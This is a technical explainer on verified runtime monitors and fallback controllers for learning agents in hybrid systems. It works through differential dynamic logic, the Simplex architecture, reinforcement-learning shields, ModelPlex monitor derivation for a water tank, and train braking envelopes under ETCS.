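# Verified runtime monitors and fallback controllers for learning agents in hybrid systems

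## Hybrid systems, safety proofs and the guarding of a learning controller

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions by a computer with continuous change in the physical world. In a car, for example, the controller sets a new acceleration at separate moments, and between those moments the car's position and speed follow Newton's laws. Trains, aircraft and robots are also hybrid systems. Engineers have traditionally written the controllers by hand. Some controllers are now trained with machine learning instead, and it is very hard to confirm by inspecting a large neural network that it will always brake in time.

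Verified runtime monitoring avoids this difficulty because it requires no proof about the learned controller. Engineers describe the system in a mathematical model, prove that a certain range of actions keeps the modelled system safe, and derive a small program, the monitor, from the model. While the system runs, the monitor checks each action the learned controller proposes. If the action is within the proved range, the system carries it out. Otherwise, a fallback controller, also proved safe in the model, takes over.

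One family of these proofs uses differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. André Platzer introduced it in 2007. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) explains that it builds on older logics of necessity and possibility and of ordinary computer programs. The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements dL. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among dL's applications.

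### Why training for reward does not make a controller safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the agent, by trial and error. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training aims to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. In the most common version, the agent starts without the transition probabilities or the rewards and can learn what an action does only by taking it.

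Training is therefore dangerous almost by definition, because an agent with no data about late braking gets that data by braking late. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, describes how every agent must balance exploration (trying new actions to gather information) against exploitation (using the actions that have worked best so far), and notes that neither comes with a guarantee.

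An agent that has learned that crashes are bad can still risk them during exploitation, because its objective is an average. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 1, a crash earns −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A 30-step detour that never ends in a crash is worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. A 10-step shortcut that ends in a crash one time in twenty is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Something similar happened in one of the overview's demonstrations, in which a simulated delivery drone flew between buildings in gusty wind. Without any safety mechanism, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

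Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap between reward and safety on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into the lava. Averaged over five training runs, the unprotected agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In another of the overview's drone experiments, the unprotected agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them. An engineer could not have predicted from the method which outcome would occur.

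A heavier penalty for crashing would reverse the ranking of the two routes above, but its proper size depends on crash probabilities that the designer usually does not know. The designer can instead limit the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour. *RECREG* (2026) argues that such constraints are often inappropriate where safety is critical, because they hold only in expectation. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into an adjustable penalty in the reward. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

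A shield enforces safety separately from the reward, using a monitor and a fallback placed between the agent and its environment. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one, such as braking. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, with safety rules written in temporal logic. Both kinds of shield work from the first training step, when the agent's choices are still close to random, because they do not depend on anything the agent has learned.

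### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement is older than its use with learning agents. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to let factories and defence systems replace software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had demonstrated a better production process on a pilot line. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

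The standard protection against failure at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and take the majority's output. This doesn't protect against design errors, since every copy contains them, and it makes upgrades awkward. A minority of upgraded computers would be outvoted, while a bug in an upgraded majority would bring the system down. Sha and his co-authors therefore allowed the redundant controllers to differ, provided that each met the same safety requirements. They compared this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the control software as it ran. Whatever bugs they introduced, the control never became worse than it had been under the trusted controller.

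This design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that model, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had by then been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

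The 777 example also illustrates Sha's criterion for the decision module, which is that a command is acceptable if the simple controller can still cope with the resulting state. The module does not have to determine whether the complex controller's command is the right one, which is often impossible. Nor does the simple controller have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, requires only that the simple controller can maintain or recover safety. For example, a fallback for a self-driving car does not need to be able to complete the trip if it can pull over.

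The boundary must trigger the switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe, but not so early that the better controller is hardly used. A safety proof in dL can determine this boundary exactly. For this reason, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), a method for deriving monitors from dL models, places its monitors in a Simplex arrangement.

### Hybrid programs and the two modalities

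In dL, a state assigns a real number to every variable, for example 0 to position, 20 to speed and −2 to acceleration. A hybrid program describes how states can change, in a notation like a small programming language with differential equations added.

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e, instantly |
| `x := *` | Sets x to an arbitrary real number |
| `?Q` | Goes on if the condition Q is true; otherwise discards the run |
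| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, including none, as long as Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | Runs α, then β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including none |

Several of these operators are nondeterministic, meaning that the program doesn't specify which of several things happens. Platzer gives two reasons for wanting this. The first is that some behaviour can't be known for sure, such as what the car in front will do. The second is that engineers may do better to leave out details of their own controller. Even if they know exactly how a car's software picks its acceleration from the speed limit, the gear and the passengers' comfort, they may write only "accelerate or brake", since the simpler model is easier to analyse and covers more controllers. Tests can then rule out choices. For example, the program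 `a := *; ?(−2 ≤ a ≤ 1)` represents a controller that picks any acceleration from −2 to 1, because the test discards every run with another value.

The meaning of a hybrid program α is the set of pairs of states (s, t) such that some run of α starts in s and ends in t. Two modalities express properties of these runs. The formula `[α]P` is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state, and `⟨α⟩P` is true if P holds after at least one. Either modality can be defined using the other, since "some run ends in P" means the same as "not every run ends in not-P".

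The box formula covers the state after every run, and therefore every moment during a run as well. A differential equation may stop at any time, so each of those moments is the end of some shorter run.

A safety claim usually has the form `Init → [α] Safe`, which means that every run of α from a state satisfying the initial condition ends safely. The initial condition is easy to leave incomplete. In Platzer's example, the claim that a bouncing ball starting at height H never rises above H is false, because the ball could start with an upward velocity. To prove the claim, the modeller must add that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls downwards, along with an assumption about how the ball bounces.

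### A train that must stop

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train as their simplest example. The railway's scheduler has cleared the train to travel as far as a point e on the track and no further. The train's position is x and its speed is v. In each control cycle the driver, human or otherwise, either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and the next cycle begins after at most T seconds. In dL:

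```
Init  ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl  ≡  (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
Plant ≡  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe  ≡  x ≤ e

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe
```

The variable t is a clock. The condition t ≤ T stops the motion after at most T seconds so that the controller can run again. This sets only an upper limit, so the proof also covers a controller that reacts sooner, as *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) points out for a similar car model. The condition v ≥ 0 means that braking stops the train and does not send it backwards.

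The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could do so for the full T seconds and still stop at or before e. Accelerating for that long takes it vT + AT²/2 along the track and raises its speed to v + AT, from which it needs a further (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop.

Take a train at x = 0 with a speed of 20 m/s, B = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s. If it brakes now, it stops after 20²/4 = 100 m. If it accelerates for one second first, it covers 20.5 m, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 110.25 m to stop, for a total of 130.75 m. If e is at 150 m, the controller may do either. If e is at 120 m, it may only brake. If e is at 90 m, even full braking carries the train 10 m too far, and the initial condition excludes this case.

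In the 150 m case, after a second of acceleration the train is at 20.5 m and moving at 21 m/s. Accelerating again would put the stopping point at 163 m, so the test fails and the train has to brake. If each cycle lasts the full second, the train must brake for five cycles, slowing to 11 m/s, before the test allows it to accelerate again.

### Four proof obligations

The program can repeat its cycle any number of times, so checking every run individually is impossible. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle and implies safety. For the train, the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, together with the assumption that A, B and T are positive. The inequality means that if the train braked now, it would stop at or before e. A guarantee for a shielded train requires proving that four formulas, called proof obligations, hold in every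 state.

| Obligation | Formula | Why it holds for the train |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant holds initially | `Init → Inv` | The two conditions are the same |
| Every cycle preserves it | `Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv` | Braking does not move the stopping point, and the test limits how far acceleration moves it |
| It implies safety | `Inv → Safe` | v²/(2B) is never negative, so x ≤ e |
| It always leaves a permitted action | `Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true` | Braking has no test to fail |

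Most of the proof consists of showing that each cycle preserves s ≤ e, where s = x + v²/(2B) is the train's stopping point. The rate of change of s is v + va/B. Under braking, a = −B and the rate is zero, because the train moves forward exactly as fast as its braking distance shrinks. Under acceleration, a = A and the rate is v(1 + A/B), which is never negative, so s is largest at the end of the cycle, and the test compared that value with e. Whichever action the controller took, s is still at most e when the next cycle begins, so the same argument applies to every later cycle.

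The safety condition x ≤ e cannot serve as an invariant. A train one metre short of e at 20 m/s satisfies it but is certain to violate it within a fraction of a second. A monitor that checks only for x > e has the same defect because, as Platzer points out in the lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, the system is already unsafe by the time the monitor reacts.

The need for a permitted action is easy to overlook because the first three obligations can all hold without one. Suppose a modeller deletes the braking branch and keeps only guarded acceleration. With e at 120 m, the test fails and the controller has no runs, so any statement about all its runs is vacuously true. Preservation still holds and the safety proof still goes through, but a real train at 20 m/s has no approved action.

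The formula `⟨Ctrl⟩ true` rules this out. It is true in a state exactly when the controller has at least one run from there, meaning an action whose tests all succeed. If the invariant implies the formula, a fallback exists wherever the invariant holds. For controllers without loops, differential equations or quantifiers, Feng and colleagues prove that a computable function can take any state satisfying the invariant and return a permitted action. An automatic solver can in principle search for that action at runtime, but in practice engineers name it in advance, such as full braking for the train. This takes little extra work, because proving that the invariant implies the formula means finding such an action anyway.

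Preservation also ensures that the next cycle has a permitted action. It covers every action that the controller model permits, including the fallback, so after a cycle on the fallback the invariant still holds and a permitted action is again available. The train can therefore keep braking until it stops.

*RDFdL* (2026) notes that KeYmaera X supports "every run" formulas well but "some run" formulas much less well. This hardly matters for proving that an action is available, because the controller contains no differential equation and the formula reduces to arithmetic. Feng and colleagues add that if the differential equations have polynomial solutions and the model contains no unknown functions, as with the train, an algorithm can in principle settle all the proof obligations. But finding the invariant usually takes some understanding of the physics.

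### What the proof leaves to the learner

The train proof describes a control envelope, a controller model that permits a set of actions in each state and is safe whichever of them the driver takes. The set can contain many more than two choices. Feng and colleagues also treat a train that may request any acceleration between −B and A. With the numbers above and e at 120 m, such a train need not brake fully, because one second of coasting takes it 20 m forward and leaves exactly the 100 m it needs to stop. With e at 110 m, it must brake at about 0.98 m/s² or harder, roughly half its full braking power.

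The best of these actions depends on the timetable, the energy bill and passenger comfort, none of which the proof covers. Reinforcement learning can optimise any mixture of those aims while the monitor checks one inequality per cycle and overrides the agent's choice when the inequality fails. Justified speculative control, the method Feng and colleagues build on, confines a learning agent to a verified dL envelope in this way. The proof remains valid if engineers retrain or replace the agent, because no part of the agent appears in it.

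The proof applies only to the train in the model, and B = 2 is an assumption about wheels and rails. If the rails are wet and the real train brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 133 m to stop from 20 m/s, not 100. With e at 120 m, the invariant check would pass and the fallback would brake as hard as it could, but the train would stop 13 m past e. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors therefore compare the observed motion with the model as well as checking the controller's choices.

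## A water tank: deriving monitors from a safety proof

Mitsch and Platzer presented ModelPlex in 2014, and in the longer 2016 version they automated the derivation of its monitors in KeYmaera X. Their running example, a water tank that must not overflow, is simple enough for a reader to follow the whole derivation by hand.

The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. The drain can remove at most 1 litre per second. In dL:

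```
Init  ≡  0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0
Ctrl  ≡  f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
Plant ≡  t := 0; {x' = f, t' = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
Safe  ≡  0 ≤ x ≤ m

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe
```

The upper limit on f assumes that the full ε seconds may pass before the next decision. The tank has room for m − x more litres, so an inflow of (m − x)/ε fills it in that time. With a capacity of 1 litre, a level of 0.6 litres and a two-second cycle, the controller may choose any inflow up to 0.4/2 = 0.2 litres per second. The safety condition can serve as the loop invariant because a cycle that begins with the level between 0 and m also ends with it there. The test limits the rise, and the condition x ≥ 0 keeps the modelled level from falling below zero.

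The model is simpler than a real tank, which has two valves instead of one adjustable flow, and in which the water level and pipes affect how fast water moves. Mitsch and Platzer say a real system fits the model if it reaches only states that the model can reach. A controller that uses half the permitted inflow fits, and so does one that runs more often than every ε seconds, but one that runs less often doesn't. Nobody can prove in advance that a real tank fits, since that would take a perfect description of the tank, so ModelPlex checks the fit during each run.

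### Why the obvious checks come too late

Suppose a learned controller commands an inflow of 0.45 litres per second when the level in a 1-litre tank is 0.6. A monitor that checks only whether the tank has overflowed detects no violation, because the level is still 0.6. The tank is full after about 0.9 seconds. By the next measurement, the total volume, including the water already in the tank, has reached 1.5 litres, so 0.5 litres have overflowed.

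Checking the invariant makes no difference for the tank, because its invariant and safety condition are the same formula. The train's invariant is stricter than its safety condition, so checking it would give an earlier warning. That warning would still come too late, because the safety proof covers the fallback only when it starts from a state where the invariant holds.

The invariant can also hold while the model is failing. Suppose the controller drains the tank at 0.1 litres per second from a level of 0.6. After two seconds the level should be 0.4, but the sensor reads 0.7. This is well within the safe range, but something missing from the model is adding 0.15 litres per second, so the proof no longer applies. A useful monitor has to reject the command of 0.45 before the valve opens and the reading of 0.7 as soon as it arrives.

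### Turning a change of state into a formula

A running system can record the values of its variables before and after each cycle. Let x, f and t stand for the earlier values and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the later ones. The system fits the model so far if the model could have produced this change.

The monitor therefore needs to establish whether the recorded pair of states belongs to the set of pairs that defines the model. The set is infinite and no computer can store it, but the "some run" modality of dL expresses membership in it:

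```
⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

This formula is true in the earlier state exactly when at least one run of the model ends with the later values. Mitsch and Platzer prove this equivalence for every hybrid program, provided the variables the program never writes have the same values in both states. One run is enough to explain what a sensor has measured, although the safety proof had to cover every run.

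In principle the formula is a perfect monitor, but to evaluate it, a computer would have to search through repetitions, flows and durations and solve differential equations before the next command is due. ModelPlex therefore looks for a formula F that contains only arithmetic and comparisons and that implies the original. Implication in this one direction is enough for safety, because the model allows the change whenever F is true. If F is false for a change that the model allows, the system switches to the fallback unnecessarily.

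ModelPlex finds F by trying to prove the "some run" formula. The proof can't succeed, because the model can't get from every set of starting values to every set of final values. But each proof rule replaces a piece of the program with a simpler condition, and when no program is left, the proof would succeed if the remaining unproved conditions held. The monitor checks those conditions against measured values at runtime, and each time they hold, the proof is complete for that cycle. Platzer's lecture slides call this "turning provers upside down".

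### The derivation, rule by rule

In the table, Υ abbreviates the three equations x = x⁺, f = f⁺ and t = t⁺.

| Rule | Formula that remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | `⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ Υ` |
| Loop | `⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩ Υ` |
| Sequence, arbitrary assignment | `∃f ⟨?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m−x)/ε)⟩ ⟨Plant⟩ Υ` |
| Test | `∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m−x)/ε ∧ ⟨Plant⟩ Υ)` |
| Differential equation | `∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m−x)/ε ∧ ∃T≥0 (∀s∈[0,T] (x+fs ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x+fT = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺))` |
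| Substitution | `−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m−x)/ε ∧ t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ ∀s∈[0,t⁺] (x+f⁺s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x⁺ = x+f⁺t⁺` |
| Quantifier elimination | `−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m−x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x+f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x+f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε` |

The loop rule holds because if one pass through the loop can produce the change, then some number of passes can. It is the only step in the table that doesn't also work in reverse. This matters little because the monitor runs once per cycle and compares states one cycle apart, but a system that missed a measurement and compared states two cycles apart could get a false alarm.

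The sequence rule splits the program into its parts. For the assignment `f := *`, "some run" becomes "there is some f". The condition in the test enters the formula unchanged.

The differential equation takes the most work. Its solution after T seconds is x + fT for the level and T for the clock, and the prover first confirms that this solves the equation. The rule then replaces the program with the condition that there is a duration T such that the level is never negative and the clock never exceeds ε at any time s up to T, and the values at T match the recorded ones.

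At this point the formula still contains the quantifiers "there is some f" and "there is some T", but it also contains the equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺. Only the recorded values satisfy these equations, so substituting them removes both quantifiers. The 2016 method keeps each quantifier until an equation determines the variable's value, whereas the 2014 method had to pick a value or introduce a placeholder as soon as the quantifier appeared.

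The one remaining condition must hold at every moment s between the two measurements. The modelled level changes linearly, so it stays at or above zero throughout exactly when it is at or above zero at both ends. Quantifier elimination, a general procedure for real arithmetic, makes this simplification automatically.

With the level at 0.6, an inflow of 0.2 and a two-second cycle, the last formula accepts a new reading of exactly 1.0. It rejects 1.1. Because the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ has no tolerance, the formula also rejects 0.95, even though a small leak like this would not cause an overflow.

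An engineer could write this formula without a prover, as Mitsch and Platzer do for comparison. They point out two easy mistakes. One is to read `t := 0` as requiring t⁺ = 0, although the clock keeps running after the reset. The other is to check x ≥ 0 in only one of the two states. A larger model has many more such conditions, and the proof rules prevent these mistakes.

In this model, the controller may drain at the full 1 litre per second even from a level of 0.6. A real tank would be empty after 0.6 seconds and stay at 0, but after two seconds the formula requires a level of −1.4, so the monitor rejects the reading of 0. A fallback that drained at full rate for a whole cycle from that level would itself set off the alarm. Limiting the drain rate to x/ε, here 0.3 litres per second, avoids this.

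### What the three monitors guarantee

The formula derived above is the tank's model monitor. ModelPlex also derives a controller monitor and a prediction monitor from the same starting point. In the table, H is the condition attached to the differential equation, Inv is the loop invariant, and Plant_δ is a version of the plant that may deviate from the model by up to δ. Before a command takes effect, only the controller's variables have changed, so Υ covers only those variables at that point.

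| Monitor | What it checks | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor, at the start of each cycle | `⟨(Ctrl; Plant)*⟩ Υ` | The model has a safety proof; the first state satisfies Init; every pair of successive measurements passes; variables that the model does not change stay constant | The latest measured state satisfies the safety condition and the invariant |
| Controller monitor, before a command takes effect | `⟨Ctrl⟩ (Υ ∧ H)` | The model has a safety proof with invariant Inv; each cycle consists of the controller and then the plant; Inv holds now; the real controller changes only the variables that Ctrl changes | The control envelope permits the command, Inv still holds, and the modelled plant can run from there |
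| Prediction monitor, before a command takes effect | `⟨Ctrl⟩ (Υ ∧ H ∧ [Plant_δ] Inv)` | The same as for the controller monitor; the real plant stays within δ of the model; the next check comes within ε | Inv holds at every moment until the next check |

The theorem for the model monitor has a short proof. Each passed check shows that some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. These runs join end to end into one long run from the initial state. The safety proof covers every such run that starts where the initial condition holds, so the system must check that condition when it is switched on. In Platzer's scheme, the system turns off if that check fails.

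Two corollaries make it practical to require that everything else stays constant. One allows quantities that matter neither to the model nor to its safety, such as the water temperature, to change freely. Without it, the requirement would rule out using the monitor if the water warmed up. The other lets an engineer add explicit checks that a quantity the proof treats as constant, such as ε, does stay constant.

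The model monitor's guarantee covers only the past and the present. If a check passes, the tank is safe at the moment of measurement, but a failed check may come after the tank has already overflowed.

The controller monitor acts earlier. Its derivation can leave out the differential equation because the equation may run for zero time, so any state that satisfies H is a possible end point. For the tank, the resulting condition is essentially −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, which rejects the command of 0.45 before any water flows. The theorem assumes that the invariant holds when the controller makes its decision, and the model monitor establishes this.

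The controller monitor doesn't check what the water does after the command. In a 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer described its benefit as "safe execution of unverified implementations in perfect environments". Suppose instead that a faulty valve adds 0.05 litres per second that the model doesn't include. At a level of 0.6, the controller commands 0.2 and the controller monitor accepts it. The tank actually fills at 0.25 litres per second, so it is full after 1.6 seconds and begins to overflow. The model monitor detects the deviation at the next measurement, 0.4 seconds later, when 1.1 litres have gone in in total.

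### Allowing for a bounded disturbance

To prevent this, the prediction monitor replaces the exact plant with one in which the rate of change may be off by up to δ in either direction:

```
Plant_δ ≡ t := 0; {f − δ ≤ x' ≤ f + δ, t' = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
```

Its formula uses both modalities. It requires that some run of the controller produce the command and that every subsequent run of the disturbed plant preserve the invariant. In the worst run, the tank fills at f + δ for the full ε seconds, so the command is acceptable only if x + (f + δ)ε ≤ m, or equivalently f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ.

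For δ = 0.05, the limit at a level of 0.6 drops from 0.2 to 0.15. If the faulty valve adds its 0.05, the tank ends the cycle exactly full. If it adds nothing, the tank ends at 0.9, so the margin leaves unused a tenth of a litre that the controller could safely have filled.

The fallback must meet the same condition. In a full tank, the formula permits only f ≤ −0.05, so the fallback has to drain the tank, not just close the valves. It can always drain fast enough as long as δ is at most 1, the capacity of the drain. If more than 1 litre per second could leak in, no command would keep a full tank from overflowing. Every prediction monitor depends on a bound because, as Mitsch and Platzer put it, unbounded deviation between measurements is unsafe "no matter how hard a controller tries".

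We also need a bound to learn anything about the level between measurements. Readings of 0.6 and then 1.0, two seconds apart with an inflow of 0.2, satisfy the model monitor, but the level may have risen steadily or surged to 1.3 after one second and fallen back. Mitsch and Platzer trace this problem to an earlier result that numerical evaluation at separate points cannot in general determine which states a hybrid system reaches. An approximation with a uniform error is possible only if the rates of change have a known bound. With a bound of 0.05 on the tank's deviation, the surge is impossible, because a level that matches both readings can never have strayed more than 0.05 litres from the straight line between them.

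An engineer has to justify δ from knowledge of the valves and pipes, because the monitor cannot supply it, and the guarantee depends on that justification being sound. The model monitor helps test δ afterwards. For instance, a reading of 0.95 where the model gives 0.9 means an average disturbance of 0.025 litres per second over the cycle, although the peak may have been higher. Without any bound, the monitors still detect deviations at each measurement, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to keep the tank safe.

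The verified model should include some disturbance, because real clocks drift and sensors have errors, so a monitor that checks an exact equation would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore give a second model of the tank. The measured level may be off by up to u, the clock may run slow by up to a fraction c, and the real inflow may be up to d times the commanded one. The largest permitted inflow becomes (m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε), where x_s is the measured level. With a reading of 0.6, an error of up to 0.02, a clock up to 5% slow and up to 10% too much inflow, the limit is about 0.16.

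This second model also lets the tank drain arbitrarily fast, so a leak no longer raises an alarm. Its model monitor accepts a reading if some constant disturbance within the bounds explains it. For deviations beyond those expected, Mitsch and Platzer recommend keeping the safety proof as it is and adding the extra disturbance only to the prediction monitor. The analysis then has to cover the larger disturbance for just one cycle instead of any number of cycles.

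### When a computer can derive the monitors

No step of the tank's derivation needed ingenuity. Each kind of program has its own rule, and a known procedure handles the arithmetic at the end. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this is so for a whole class of models. An algorithm can synthesise all three monitors under these conditions:

- The model repeats a controller followed by a plant, with no further loops inside either.
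- The plant's differential equations are solvable, with solutions that real arithmetic can express.
- The disturbance in the prediction monitor is a constant δ, added to or subtracted from the modelled rate.

Under the same conditions, an algorithm can decide whether a given arithmetic formula is a correct monitor for the model. An engineer who shortens a monitor by hand can use this algorithm to check the result.

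Another loop inside the controller would need its own invariant, and there is no general method for finding one. Equations without such a solution raise a similar problem, because the prover then has to find or be given a condition that holds throughout the motion. A constant disturbance avoids this problem, since every possible motion stays within δ times the elapsed time of the solution. A disturbance that fluctuates within the bounds brings the tank to the same level as a constant one equal to its average, so the arithmetic needs to consider only constant disturbances.

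Most of the computation happens at design time. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic holds for all values can take time doubly exponential in the formula's size. Evaluating a finished monitor on known numbers takes time proportional to its length, though rounding errors need separate treatment, as the ground-robot case shows.

### The simulation and the monitor sizes

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with a capacity of 1 and a two-second cycle. They ran a controller monitor and a model monitor alongside a controller that set too high an inflow. At t = 4, the controller's third command exceeded the limit for the current level. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. Normal operation then continued until t = 12, when an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 began. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, t = 14, and the fallback took over again.

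The water stayed below the brim at t = 4 because the monitor stopped the unsafe command before it had any effect. Between t = 12 and t = 14, nothing was protecting the tank, since the simulation included no prediction monitor. The water stayed below the brim then because the disturbance was small and the controller had already reduced the inflow. With the tank at 0.6 and an inflow of 0.2, the same disturbance would have caused the overflow calculated above.

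The run also shows why a system needs both monitors. The controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance, and the model monitor alone, run only at the start of each cycle, would have caught the unsafe command one cycle late.

Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors for models from earlier case studies of cars and robots. The sizes below count arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The times are averages over 20 runs on a 2.4 GHz Intel Core i7 for two ways of applying the proof rules. One searches repeatedly for the next place to apply a rule, and the other computes each place from the previous step.

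| System | Operators | Time with repeated search | Time without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 78 | 22.9 s | 3.3 s |
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | 108 | 72.1 s | 23.4 s |
| Car obeying speed limits | 163 | 30.4 s | 2.1 s |

Even the largest of these requires very little arithmetic in each control cycle. The tank's model monitor has 58 operators, more than its controller monitor, because it also covers the motion of the water.

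The older method produced much larger monitors for some systems. It split the proof into branches that repeated nearly the same conditions, so Mitsch and Platzer used Mathematica to shorten the output. Nobody had verified that simplification, and the prover had to check the shortened monitor again, which took more than 1,000 seconds each for cruise control and the robot. For the speed-limit model, the controller monitor had 2,452 operators and the model monitor had 19,850. The newer method rewrites the program in place within a single formula, so it needs no outside simplification or second check. It reduced the speed-limit controller monitor from 2,452 operators to the 163 shown in the table.

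### What the tool could not do in 2016

The table gives sizes only for controller monitors because KeYmaera X was still at an early stage, according to Mitsch and Platzer. It did not support differential inequalities, such as the bounds in Plant_δ, or arbitrary differential equations in "some run" formulas, so they could not fully evaluate the synthesis of model and prediction monitors. The one prediction monitor they report, for the water tank, has 43 operators. They derived it in the older prover KeYmaera 3, carrying out 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

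According to the KeYmaera X developer wiki, last edited in March 2022, automatic synthesis of exact model monitors still requires solvable differential equations. For other equations, ModelPlex can now use a region from the safety proof. Many proofs rely only on the system staying within such a region, not on its exact motion. The derived monitor checks that the real motion stays within the region too. It may accept a motion that the equations rule out, but the safety proof doesn't depend on ruling it out. The technique works only if the proof first establishes the region and then discards the equations.

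The wiki also has a tank with a disturbed flow. No sensor measures the real flow, so the monitor accepts a reading if some possible value of that flow is consistent with it. Eliminating the unmeasured quantities is decidable in theory, but the automated steps "often exceed any reasonable time budget", and some of the suggested workarounds leave gaps in the chain of proof.

KeYmaera X still appears unable to synthesize prediction monitors automatically. As of March 2026, its programming reference, *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging*, lists only controller and model monitors as synthesis options. The reference includes one proof step intended for prediction monitors, marked "Unused so far". Neither the wiki nor the reference mentions support for differential inequalities in "some run" formulas, so this limit may well remain.

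An engineer can work around it by moving the disturbance into the verified model. For the tank, this means proving that a controller with the stricter test f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ is safe for the disturbed plant. At a level of 0.6, the controller monitor derived from that model permits an inflow of 0.15, as the prediction monitor did. The derivation skips the differential equation, so it works even when the tool cannot solve that equation. For example, KeYmaera X derived a controller monitor for the ground robot in the table, whose equations are not solvable in the required sense. The safety proof takes more work, because it must now cover the disturbance in every cycle.

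## Train braking: writing, proving and synthesising a safe envelope

ModelPlex turns a proved control envelope into a monitor, but an engineer first has to find the envelope. If it permits too much, the safety proof fails or holds only for a model that real trains don't fit. A more restrictive envelope may be easy to prove safe, but if it permits too little, the monitor will override a learned driver when nothing is wrong. For trains, the difficulty is predicting how far a train will travel before it stops.

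### The European Train Control System

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard for keeping trains from colliding. At level 3, a trackside computer called the radio block controller gives each train a movement authority, the stretch of track it may use, and updates it by radio. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) models this arrangement in dL. The simple model of a train that must stop before a point e is a reduced version of that model.

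In the full model, a movement authority has an end point e, a speed d that the train must not exceed beyond e, and a recommended speed for the track before it. The safety condition is x ≥ e → v ≤ d, so a train may pass e if it is slow enough, for instance to enter a tunnel. The train must start braking while it still has at least this distance left:

```
vT + AT²/2 + ((v + AT)² − d²)/(2B)
```

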